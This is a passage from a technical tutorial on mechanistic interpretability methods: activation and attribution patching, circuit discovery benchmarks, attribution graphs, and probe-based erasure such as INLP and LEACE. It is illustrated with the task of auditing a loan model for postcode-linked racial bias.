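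A patch that raises the logit difference *m* from −1 to +1 raises the probability of "Approve", relative to "Deny", from 27% to 73%. The same rise from +5 to +7 takes it from 99.3% to 99.9%. A component's importance, when measured by probability, therefore depends on how close the decision already was. Probabilities can also hide components that work against an answer. Zhang and Nanda's probability measure missed one such head because the answer's probability was already only 0.03 in the altered run and could barely fall further.

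Using only the verdict is even worse. In the postcode example, replacing the head lowers the score from +2.0 to +0.2. The model would still approve the loan, so counting changed verdicts would miss this effect, which is 60% of the total.

The logit difference can also make a damaging patch look like a partial restoration. If a file scores −3 and a patch damages the model so badly that both answers become equally likely, *m* rises to 0, and the patch seems to have closed half the gap to a file that scores +3. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

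Meng and colleagues sometimes restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that this produced peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as the sum of the layers' separate effects. The effect of restoring a group therefore cannot be attributed to its middle layer.

*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei et al., 2026) compared the joint and separate effects of pairs of components in GPT-2. For attention heads in three layers, the difference was at most about 0.005. For pairs of MLP layers, it ranged from about −37 to +11 on the professions data that Vig and colleagues used, where the model's total effect was 112. MLP layers are evidently not nearly independent in the way these heads are.

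There are more than 700 trillion ways to choose 10 heads out of 144, which is too many to test. Yan and colleagues instead allow partial replacements, use gradients to adjust them all at once, and gradually force each one to become either a full replacement or none. In one test, this was 229 times faster than adding the best component at each step, and the results were almost as good.

### Breaking and restoring

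Replacing an activation can break a behaviour or restore it. To break it, the analyst inserts an activation from a run without the behaviour into a run with it. To restore it, the analyst does the reverse. The two experiments can give opposite results for the same component.

Suppose two heads both detect proof of income, and either one is enough:

*m* = 2 min(*z*₁ + *z*₂, 1)

This is the formula from the payslip and bank statement example, except that *z*₁ and *z*₂ are now the outputs of the heads, each 1 if the file contains proof of income and 0 otherwise. Breaking one head has no effect when the file contains proof, just as removing the payslip had none. If the file has no proof, both heads output 0 and *m* is 0. Restoring the first head then changes *z*₁ to 1 and raises *m* to 2, the full effect.

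The results are the other way round if the model needs both heads, as in *m* = 2 max(*z*₁ + *z*₂ − 1, 0):

| Relation between the heads | Effect of breaking one | Effect of restoring one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | +2 |
| Both are needed | −2 | 0 |

Analysts will miss redundant components if they only break components, and will miss components that work jointly if they only restore them. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adds that breaking also finds components whose contributions are additive.

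Automated searches can also miss components that a behaviour needs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers a search that restores components one at a time and leaves each one restored if the behaviour doesn't change. When the behaviour needs two heads, restoring the first has no effect, so the search leaves it out of the results. Restoring the second then brings back the whole behaviour, because the first is still restored, and the search reports only the second.

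Full restoration is also weaker evidence than it seems. A late component receives the results of earlier computation, so restoring it can bring back the decision on its own. In the extreme case, restoring the residual stream after the last layer at the final colon always restores the score completely, but this doesn't show how the model computed the score.

### Backup components

Some components become active only when another is disabled. When researchers disabled a name mover head in GPT-2, other heads that had contributed little replaced part of its effect. A component can therefore look unimportant because the network compensates for its loss. If a head normally adds 1.0 to the score and backup heads replace 0.7 of that, disabling the head lowers the score by only 0.3.

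The figure of 0.7 comes from a study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, who find it somewhat reassuring because the remaining 0.3 is usually still visible. The remainder may not be visible if the component's contribution was small to begin with. Analysts can also restore the component in the opposite run, break it together with its likely backups, or hold later components at their original values so that they cannot compensate. Holding later components fixed measures what the head normally contributes. A lender that plans to disable a head needs to let them respond instead, because that measures what would happen if the head failed.

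### States the model would never produce

Every patched run puts the network in a state that no real application would produce. For example, one head might behave as if the postcode were 4170 when the file contains 4290. The network's response might therefore reveal little about real decisions.

Matched inputs reduce this problem because the inserted activation is one the model computes for a realistic file. They do not remove it, because the combination with the other activations is still unnatural. Repeating the experiment with several counterfactuals and in both directions provides a partial check. If a head matters for postcodes from many districts, its effect is less likely to be an accidental reaction to one odd combination. A large effect proves that the network can respond to the patch, but we need separate evidence that it responds the same way in ordinary use.

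### The subspace illusion

The problem is more serious when researchers replace only part of an activation, such as its component along a direction that seems to represent race. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can have a strong effect even if the model does not normally use the information being replaced.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for postcode 4290 and −1 for 4170, but later layers do not use it. The second changes the score by 3 times its value, but it is 0 for every real file. The activations for the two postcodes are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and neither affects the score.

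Now suppose the researcher searches for the direction with the largest patching effect and finds one that weights both entries equally. Along this direction, the two activations differ by (−1, −1). Adding this to (1, 0) gives (0, −1), and the score falls by 3. The score falls because the patch uses a difference that normally has no effect on the score to activate an entry that is normally dormant. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the postcode affects the decision through this direction.

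Replacing the whole activation reveals the mistake, because it gives (−1, 0) and leaves the score unchanged. An analyst should therefore be suspicious when a single direction has a larger effect than the entire activation that contains it. Checking whether the patched values ever occur on real files also helps.

Researchers disagree about what such cases mean. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet the definition of an illusion, and attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Their reply is a reason not to reject every direction that includes a dormant part, but the comparison with the whole activation is still worth making, since it takes only one more run.

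### Locating a fact and editing it

If patching finds where a model holds a piece of information, that may be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues tested their account of factual recall by editing the weights of a single MLP layer in the region that causal tracing had identified, for example to make the model associate the Space Needle with Paris. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved 99.6%, so the 99.8% figure alone is weak evidence that they had found the right location.

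Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) directly tested the connection between locating a fact and editing it in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They edited facts at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer. The tracing results barely predicted where an edit would work best, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had not located the fact.

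Causal tracing could still be right about where the model normally recalls facts, despite this result. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a strong enough change in one layer can override information from another. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact. Makelov and colleagues suggest another explanation, that an edit can work by activating a dormant direction, as a misleading patch does.

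The finding rules out using a successful edit to prove where information is stored, or a tracing result to decide where to edit. A lender that wants to remove the postcode's influence should try edits in several places, then rerun the counterfactual pairs and check that other decisions haven't changed.

### What a component represents

An indirect effect of −1.8 shows that the head can carry much of the postcode's influence, but it doesn't show what the head's output represents. The output might encode the district's racial makeup, its house prices or just the digits of the postcode. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. An internal state might cause the refusal because it represents toxicity, or because it responds to any mention of certain demographic groups. Patching one pair of prompts could give the same result in both cases, even though the model's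 behaviour on new requests would differ greatly between them.

Researchers can test a hypothesis about what an internal state represents by using it to predict the exact result of a patch. A Stanford AI Lab post on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model correctly describes a complex one, gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one internal state holds the sum of the first two. That state should then hold 4 for the input 1, 3, 5 and 9 for the input 4, 5, 6. If researchers insert the state from the second run into the first, the network should output 9 + 5 = 14. An output of 14 supports the hypothesis, whereas any other change in the output would show only that the state matters. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true over many pairs of inputs.

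An analyst who believes that the head in the loan model carries house prices could test this by taking its output from two more files. One has a postcode where most residents are white and prices are low, and the other has a postcode where most residents are Black and prices are high. The analyst then inserts each output separately into the run on the 4290 file. If the head carries house prices, the output from the low-price district should lower the score and the output from the high-price district should not. If the reverse happens, race is the better explanation. If both outputs lower the score, the head may carry both properties or something else that the two districts share, and the analyst needs more pairs to tell these apart.

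## Estimating many interventions from one gradient

Exact patching takes a separate run of the model for every activation it replaces. That is manageable for 480 residual-stream states but not for individual neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements from two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

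### A straight-line estimate

The model first reads both files, *x* and *x′*. A backward pass from *m* then gives the gradient for every activation in the run on *x*. For an activation *z*,

estimated effect = (*z*(*x′*) − *z*(*x*)) · gradient of *m* at *z*(*x*)

This is a first-order Taylor estimate, which assumes that *m* changes linearly as *z* moves from one value to the other. Suppose a head's two-entry output is (1.0, 0.5) for postcode 4290 and (0.4, 1.5) for postcode 4170. If the gradient in the 4290 run is (2.0, −0.9), the estimate is −0.6 × 2.0 + 1.0 × (−0.9) = −2.1. Exact patching of this head might give −1.8.

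Attribution patching uses the same calculation as gradient times input, but replaces the embedding with the change in activations between two runs. It estimates the indirect effect from causal mediation, so it is both a gradient method and a causal mediation method. Its results look like those of an intervention, but it can fail in the same ways as other gradient methods.

In *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method, Nanda estimates the speedup for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four runs, making it roughly 30,000 times faster. The estimates for heads in one layer add up to the estimate for the layer's whole attention output, but estimates from different layers do not add up this way, because part of an early head's effect passes through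 later heads.

Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses and recommends checking the highest-scoring components with exact patching. This check catches overestimated components, wasting one run on each, but it may never reach components that the method underestimated.

### The missing curvature

Suppose the score depends on a single number *a* in the network:

*m*(*a*) = 4*a* − 2*a*²

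The analyst wants to know the effect of moving *a* from 0 to 1. The slope at 0 is 4, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 4. The true effect is *m*(1) − *m*(0) = 2, because the slope falls steadily and reaches 0 at *a* = 1. In the opposite direction, from 1 to 0, the true effect is −2, but the starting slope is 0, so the estimate is 0 and the analyst would miss the component.

The next term of the Taylor expansion is half the second derivative times the square of the change, or ½ × (−4) × 1² = −2. Adding it to the first estimate gives 4 − 2 = 2, which is exact because this function has no higher-order terms.

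Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply this expansion to real networks. If δ is the change in an activation, then

error = true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀ*H*δ + remainder

Here *H* is a Hessian again, but it records how *m* curves as the activation changes. Their reliability score compares the second-order term with the estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀ*H*δ| / |estimate|

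In the example, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. Despite the name, a low score is good. A score near 0 means curvature hardly matters, and a score near 1 means curvature could cancel the estimate or reverse its sign.

Most of the curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, not from the component. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the whole path from that neuron to the output. The path's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

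### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang propose screening all components with attribution patching, flagging those with a high reliability score, and correcting the flagged estimates by adding ½ δᵀ*H*δ. The correction needs only the product *H*δ, which comes from a second backward pass through the gradient calculation.

If the change is large, the correction can overshoot, so a multi-step version divides the path between the two activations into equal steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at each. With five steps, the upper bound on the remaining error falls by a factor of 25.

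The table gives average errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model completes sentences like the one about John and Mary.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
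| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The five-step correction cut the error for Llama on names by 82%, the largest reduction at that scale. It barely helped on facts, which is a concern for the loan model because knowing what a postcode implies is probably closer to recalling a fact than to copying a name. However, the factual inputs differed by a random token, and a carefully matched pair might give better estimates. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error.

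One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th, making it more likely to be checked by an analyst with time for only a few components.

The flags are less precise than this case suggests. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large.

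The second-order correction takes one forward and two backward passes for each component. An exact patch takes one forward pass and has no approximation error, so anyone with enough compute to correct a component's estimate could patch the component instead. Zhang and Wang's explanation of the errors therefore seems more useful for an audit than their correction.

In a follow-up paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that on a single prompt, the estimation errors for many components in a layer tend to have the same sign. They patch a small representative sample exactly, take the median error, and add it to every unchecked estimate. They use their remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

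With 256 exact patches per layer, this lowered the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The sample has to be representative, because using the median error of the largest components instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings. On Gemma, both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the gain came mostly from estimating the smaller ones more accurately.

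Errors can also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues learned each component's typical error from earlier prompts and used it to correct the component's average effect on new ones. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion, where the second-order correction had done little. But it increased the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the name task, so an auditor would need to test a learned correction on new files before relying on it.

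### Repairs to the backward pass

Attention is a common source of missed components. A head's attention weights come from a softmax, which is almost flat when one token has nearly all the weight. Suppose a token's match score is 6 in one run and −2 in the other, so its attention weights are 0.998 and 0.12. If *m* changes by 3 per unit of weight, the true effect is about −2.6. But the slope of the softmax at 6 is only 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate is −8 × 0.0025 × 3 = −0.06.

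AtP* from Kramár and colleagues fixes this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, it would recover the full −2.6.

AtP* also deals with effects that nearly cancel. If a component raises *m* by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer, its true effect is 0.2. A slight error in estimating the indirect effect, say −2.0 instead of −1.8, reduces the total estimate to zero. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In the example, blocking the later layer leaves only the direct effect of 2.0.

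Kramár and colleagues compared approaches on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Ordinary attribution patching found the most important components faster than the other approaches, and AtP* missed fewer of them. They also patched random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be. Zhang and Wang argue that fixes like AtP* are incomplete because they address only local curvature, but did not compare their own method with AtP*.

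*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with the coefficients that layer-wise relevance propagation uses. The method still needs two forward passes and one backward pass. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the name task, the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP. RelP also did better in the seven other models tested, but all these comparisons used 100 prompts from one task. RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it attributes no effect to a component that matters only because it changes which tokens a later head attends to.

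A third option is to average the gradient over several points between the two runs, as Integrated Gradients does. In the example with 4*a* − 2*a*², the slope falls evenly from 4 to 0, so its average is 2, the true effect.

### When the estimates say nothing

Results from one model may not carry over to another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots using camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instruction, for example by replacing "left" with "right", a noun with a synonym, or the whole text with an empty string, and measured how the activations in each layer affected the error in the robot's predicted movement.

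Estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Instructions with reversed directions caused the clearest failures. In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching estimated an effect near zero or slightly positive when the exact effect was clearly negative.

Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation effect, but leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097. Another possible reason is that they patched the residual stream, where Nanda had already found the approximation poor in GPT-2. But they also patched the residual stream in GR00T N1.7, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Neither model writes decisions about people, but both contain transformers. The estimates for π0.5 would not have revealed the problem without exact patches, so an auditor should patch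 a sample of components exactly in every new model, including some with low estimates.

### From scores to circuits

A ranking of components does not show how they work together through the connections between them, called edges, which are also part of a circuit. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, extends the estimate to edges. The method multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, which scores every edge with the same three passes. An earlier method, ACDC, works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time with an exact patch and removing the edge if the score hardly changes.

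To build a circuit from edge scores, researchers usually average the scores over many inputs. They then either keep the highest-scoring edges or start from the output and add the strongest edges leading into the circuit. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which edges the model can do without. Barez and colleagues note that these methods often find smaller circuits, but that the results depend on random starting values and training settings.

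The usual test of a circuit keeps its edges as they are in the run on *x* and gives everything else its value from the run on *x′*. Faithfulness is then

(circuit's score − score with everything replaced) / (full model's score − score with everything replaced)

If the full model scores +2.0 with postcode 4290, −1.0 with everything replaced, and +1.4 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, so a circuit for loan decisions could easily omit a pathway that determines the outcome in some cases.

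### Results on the MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods for finding circuits in four language models, on the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. They measured faithfulness at many circuit sizes, so that the results would not depend on where a researcher draws the line. One of their measures is the average distance between a method's faithfulness and 1, where 0 is best:

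| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Gemma-2, colours | Llama-3.1, easy science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| The same with averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |

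EAP-IG-inputs did best overall. It mixes the embeddings of the two inputs in several proportions, runs the model on each mixture and averages the gradients. With five mixtures, it takes about five times as much compute as the basic version. Circuits made of whole components did much worse, partly because including a component means including all of its outgoing edges, even the unimportant ones.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples because it took so long to run. It also tests each edge separately and can miss redundant ones, so measuring each edge's effect accurately does not guarantee a good circuit.

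A second measure, average faithfulness, is higher for circuits that favour the correct answer, so a circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that oppose that answer. This measure is useful for finding the components that support an answer. But an auditor explaining why a model denied a loan also needs to find the components that favoured approval, so the distance measure is more suitable.

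*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported gains from two approaches in a later competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, then chose among the rest by solving an optimisation problem instead of adding them one by one. The second approach usually matched or slightly improved on EAP-IG-inputs, but it did worse on the colour questions with Llama-3.1, where its distance was 0.45 and that of EAP-IG-inputs was 0.14.

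### Attribution graphs

Even a faithful circuit may consist of parts with no clear meaning, such as "the MLP block in layer 14". Attribution graphs instead use learned features. A feature might respond to mentions of low house prices. The features usually come from a transcoder, a second network trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input while keeping only a few features active at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are similar, but they reconstruct the activation they receive.

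The graph rests on a replacement model, in which transcoders stand in for the MLP blocks while the original attention heads and residual stream remain. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe software that builds such graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. For a given prompt, it fixes the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens:

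contribution = source feature's activation × effect of one unit of the source on the target's input

If a feature for postcode 4170 has an activation of 3.0, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the input of a feature for low house prices, the edge between them has a weight of 1.2. This weight has no Taylor error because the frozen model is linear between features.

An edge in an attribution graph is a contribution to the computation on one file, whereas an edge score from attribution patching concerns the difference between two files. An analyst can therefore make a graph for the Carter denial without choosing a counterfactual, and can trace it back from *m* instead of from a single logit. The graph will include much that is unrelated to the postcode, such as features that recognise a form or prepare for a one-word answer.

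The calculation is exact only for the frozen replacement model. Transcoders do not reproduce MLP outputs perfectly, so the graph contains error nodes that hold the difference. These nodes cannot be interpreted, and if much of the score flows from them, the graph may miss an important part of the mechanism. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show that a head carried information from the postcode to the final colon, but not why the head attended to the postcode instead of the debt ratio.

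The features may not match the concepts an auditor cares about. People label them by reading the texts that activate them most strongly, and Hanna and colleagues note that researchers have no settled way to evaluate these labels. In a separate part of the MIB benchmark that tested how well methods locate a given concept, SAE features did no better than the ordinary entries of the activation vector. The software also removes weak nodes and edges to make the graph readable, so the graph can omit minor routes.

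An analyst can test the graph by changing a feature and recording the logits. If the graph for the Carter file suggests that the postcode lowers *m* through a feature for low house prices, the analyst can set that feature to its value from the 4290 run. A rise in *m* would support this account. If *m* stays the same, the postcode may act through another feature, an error node or the attention weights that the graph holds fixed.

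## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe for the racial makeup of a district gives an analyst a direction in activation space. To test whether the model uses the information along this direction, the analyst changes the activation along it, lets the later layers compute as usual, and measures the decision score *m*. This test is narrower than replacing a head's whole output, which may also encode house prices and the digits of the postcode.

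### Four ways to change an activation

Let *v* be the activation and *u* the direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product *v*·*u* gives the activation's position along the direction. Suppose *u* = (1, 0), files from majority-Black districts average 3 along *u*, and other files average 1. The Carter file has the activation (3, 5). Researchers can change it in four ways:

| Intervention | Formula | (3, 5) becomes |
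|---|---|---|
| Projecting the direction out | *v* − (*v*·*u*)*u* | (0, 5) |
| Affine editing to the midpoint *b* = 2 | *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u* | (2, 5) |
| Steering with strength *c* = −2 | *v* + *cu* | (1, 5) |
| Swapping with a file at (0.6, 7) | *v* + (0.6 − *v*·*u*)*u* | (0.6, 5) |

Projecting out sets the position along *u* to zero, which may not be a neutral value. Here the group averages along *u* are 1 and 3, so an activation of (0, 5) is unlike that of a typical file from either group. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, report that this method worked on a Gemma-2 and a Mistral model in early trials but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

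They therefore used affine editing, which moves the activation to the midpoint between the two group averages:

*v′* = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

In the example, *b* = (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The Carter file is at 3, so the edit subtracts 1 × *u* and gives (2, 5). A file at (1, 4) moves to (2, 4). Both files are now at 2 along *u*, and their other entries are unchanged. Karvonen and Marks make this edit at every token and in every layer.

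Suppose the edit raises the Carter file's score from −0.4 to +0.1 and lowers the score of the copy with postcode 4290 from +0.7 to +0.4. The gap between the two scores falls from 1.1 to 0.3, so most of the postcode's effect depended on this direction. The gap is a better measure than either score alone, because an edit can raise or lower every score for reasons unrelated to race.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, called a steering vector, to test whether the score responds when the information changes. Erasure instead tests whether the model needs the information. With *c* = −2, steering moves the Carter file to the other group's average. An analyst can try several values of *c* and check whether *m* changes steadily. Results from a very large *c* are poor evidence about ordinary decisions, because no real file would produce such activations.

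Swapping replaces an activation's component along *u* with the component from another file's activation. This is activation patching restricted to one direction, and it doesn't require choosing a neutral value or a strength.

### Learning which directions to swap

Researchers can also find the direction for a swap without a probe, for example with distributed alignment search (DAS). They propose a variable that the model might compute and predict how the output should change when the variable's value changes. They then use gradient descent to search for directions along which a swap produces the predicted outputs.

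Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the idea with a network that gives a positive output only if both of its inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are 1. Its two hidden values are

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and its output is *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8. For the inputs 0 and 1, the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.20. Suppose a researcher wants to change the first input to 1 inside the network, which should make the output positive. Copying *h*₁ from the run on 1 and 1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still negative, because *h*₁ mixes the two inputs.

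Rotating the pair of hidden values by 20 degrees undoes the mixing, so the first coordinate is exactly *x*₁. Swapping this coordinate and rotating back gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28 and an output of +0.08, as predicted. In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to swap.

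Even perfect predictions leave some doubt about what the swapped subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. They found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal", and swapping it gave the predicted answer every time. But further analysis showed that the subspace consisted of separate representations of the two words. Similarly, a subspace that seems to represent whether a postcode is in a majority-Black district might only represent the postcode itself. An analyst could test for this by asking the model which city the postcode is in and checking whether the swap changes that answer too.

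Distributed alignment search (DAS) selects subspaces for their effect on the output, so it can produce a subspace illusion, in which swapping a subspace's values changes the output by activating a normally dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 that contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that the risk is lower in the residual stream. A probe's direction is less prone to this illusion because the researcher did not choose it for its effect on the output.

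### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erased grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how many words BERT still predicted correctly. The erasure method, INLP, trains a linear probe, projects out the directions the probe relies on, and trains a new probe on what remains, repeating until the probes do no better than always guessing the most common label.

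BERT could see the words it was predicting and got 94% of them right before any erasure. The results, in percent, were:

| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right after erasure | Words right after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
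| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues report no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy for a property and how much BERT needed that property. The probe was most accurate for names, but erasing them lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by only 11 percentage points. Erasing phrase boundaries did not lower it, although the probes found them much more often than guessing would. Six properties are weak evidence of a general pattern, especially since always guessing the most common label is already 86% accurate for names. The phrase-boundary result is more convincing, because it clearly shows that a probe can decode information BERT did not need at that layer.

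The sizes of the drops are less reliable. INLP removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations to erase grammatical relations, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

### Complete removal with little damage

Erasure can fail by leaving behind some of the property, which the model can still use, or by removing other information that the model needs. On the first failure, *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can predict the property better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property.

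One half of the proof shows that when every group has the same average activation, no linear probe has a lower expected error than the best constant guess. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activation, so its average output is the same for every group. The usual measures of a probe's error are convex, so always guessing that shared average gives an expected error no higher than the probe's.

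The paper's erasure method, LEACE, makes the average activation the same for every value of the property while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no property it needs to remove only one direction, whereas INLP removed 22 to erase information about where phrases end.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with both methods. BERT again began at 94% of words right:

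| Erased property | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | LEACE | Random, same number as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property's own directions in two of the three cases, whereas with LEACE, erasing the property always did more damage. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but erasing them lowers performance by about 7 points instead of 85.

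Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure the two kinds of failure with validation probes, trained on different data from the probe that guides the intervention. Completeness is how closely the validation probe's output matches the goal. If the goal is to change "majority-Black" to "not majority-Black" and the probe gives the new value a probability of 90%, completeness is 0.9. For erasure, the goal is a probability of 50% for each value. If the probe still gives the old value 80%, its output is 0.3 from the goal, out of a largest possible distance of 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4.

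Selectivity here measures how little the edit changes the outputs of the validation probes for other properties. (Hewitt and Liang use the word for the gap between a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.) A loan analyst might check that the probes for house prices and income give nearly the same results before and after the edit.

On a task about singular and plural verbs, Canby and colleagues found that stronger interventions were more complete but less selective. In BERT's last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. A method that used the same kind of probe to push activations to the opposite value scored 1.00 and 0.72. Part of this difference may come from the measurement. The subject of a real English sentence is singular or plural, so the validation probes were not trained on activations that were neither. This is less of a problem for racial makeup,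 because a midpoint can correspond to a mixed district. The comparison did not include LEACE.

### Controls for an intervention

Almost any change to a network makes it somewhat worse, so researchers compare each erasure with removing the same number of random directions. In LLaMA 7B, erasing part-of-speech information from every layer with LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69.

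An intervention can pass this control even if part of its effect comes from removing information other than the property. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, even further from the random result. *LEACE* attributes the difference to damage to other useful information. Random directions usually carry little useful information, so removing something correlated with the property can easily have a larger effect than removing a random direction. In the loan model, a probe for race may have picked up house prices, and erasing its direction would then remove some information about both.

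Elazar and colleagues used a second control. They gave the model the correct label of the erased property, retrained the layers after the erasure, and checked whether accuracy recovered. With the 12 parts of speech, BERT's accuracy returned to 97%. With grammatical relations it reached only 74%, so INLP had removed something else too. A loan analyst could also erase house prices separately and compare the effects.

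The edited model's output must also stay coherent. If the model answers a loan file with neither "Approve" nor "Deny", a change in *m* shows only that the edit broke the model. The analyst should report how many answers are still valid and how much the edit shifts the probabilities of other tokens.

### A truth probe taken apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied these controls to the individual features behind a probe. They gave Gemma-2-9B true and false statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and told it to answer wrongly. Their decision score was the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". At layer 20, a truth probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

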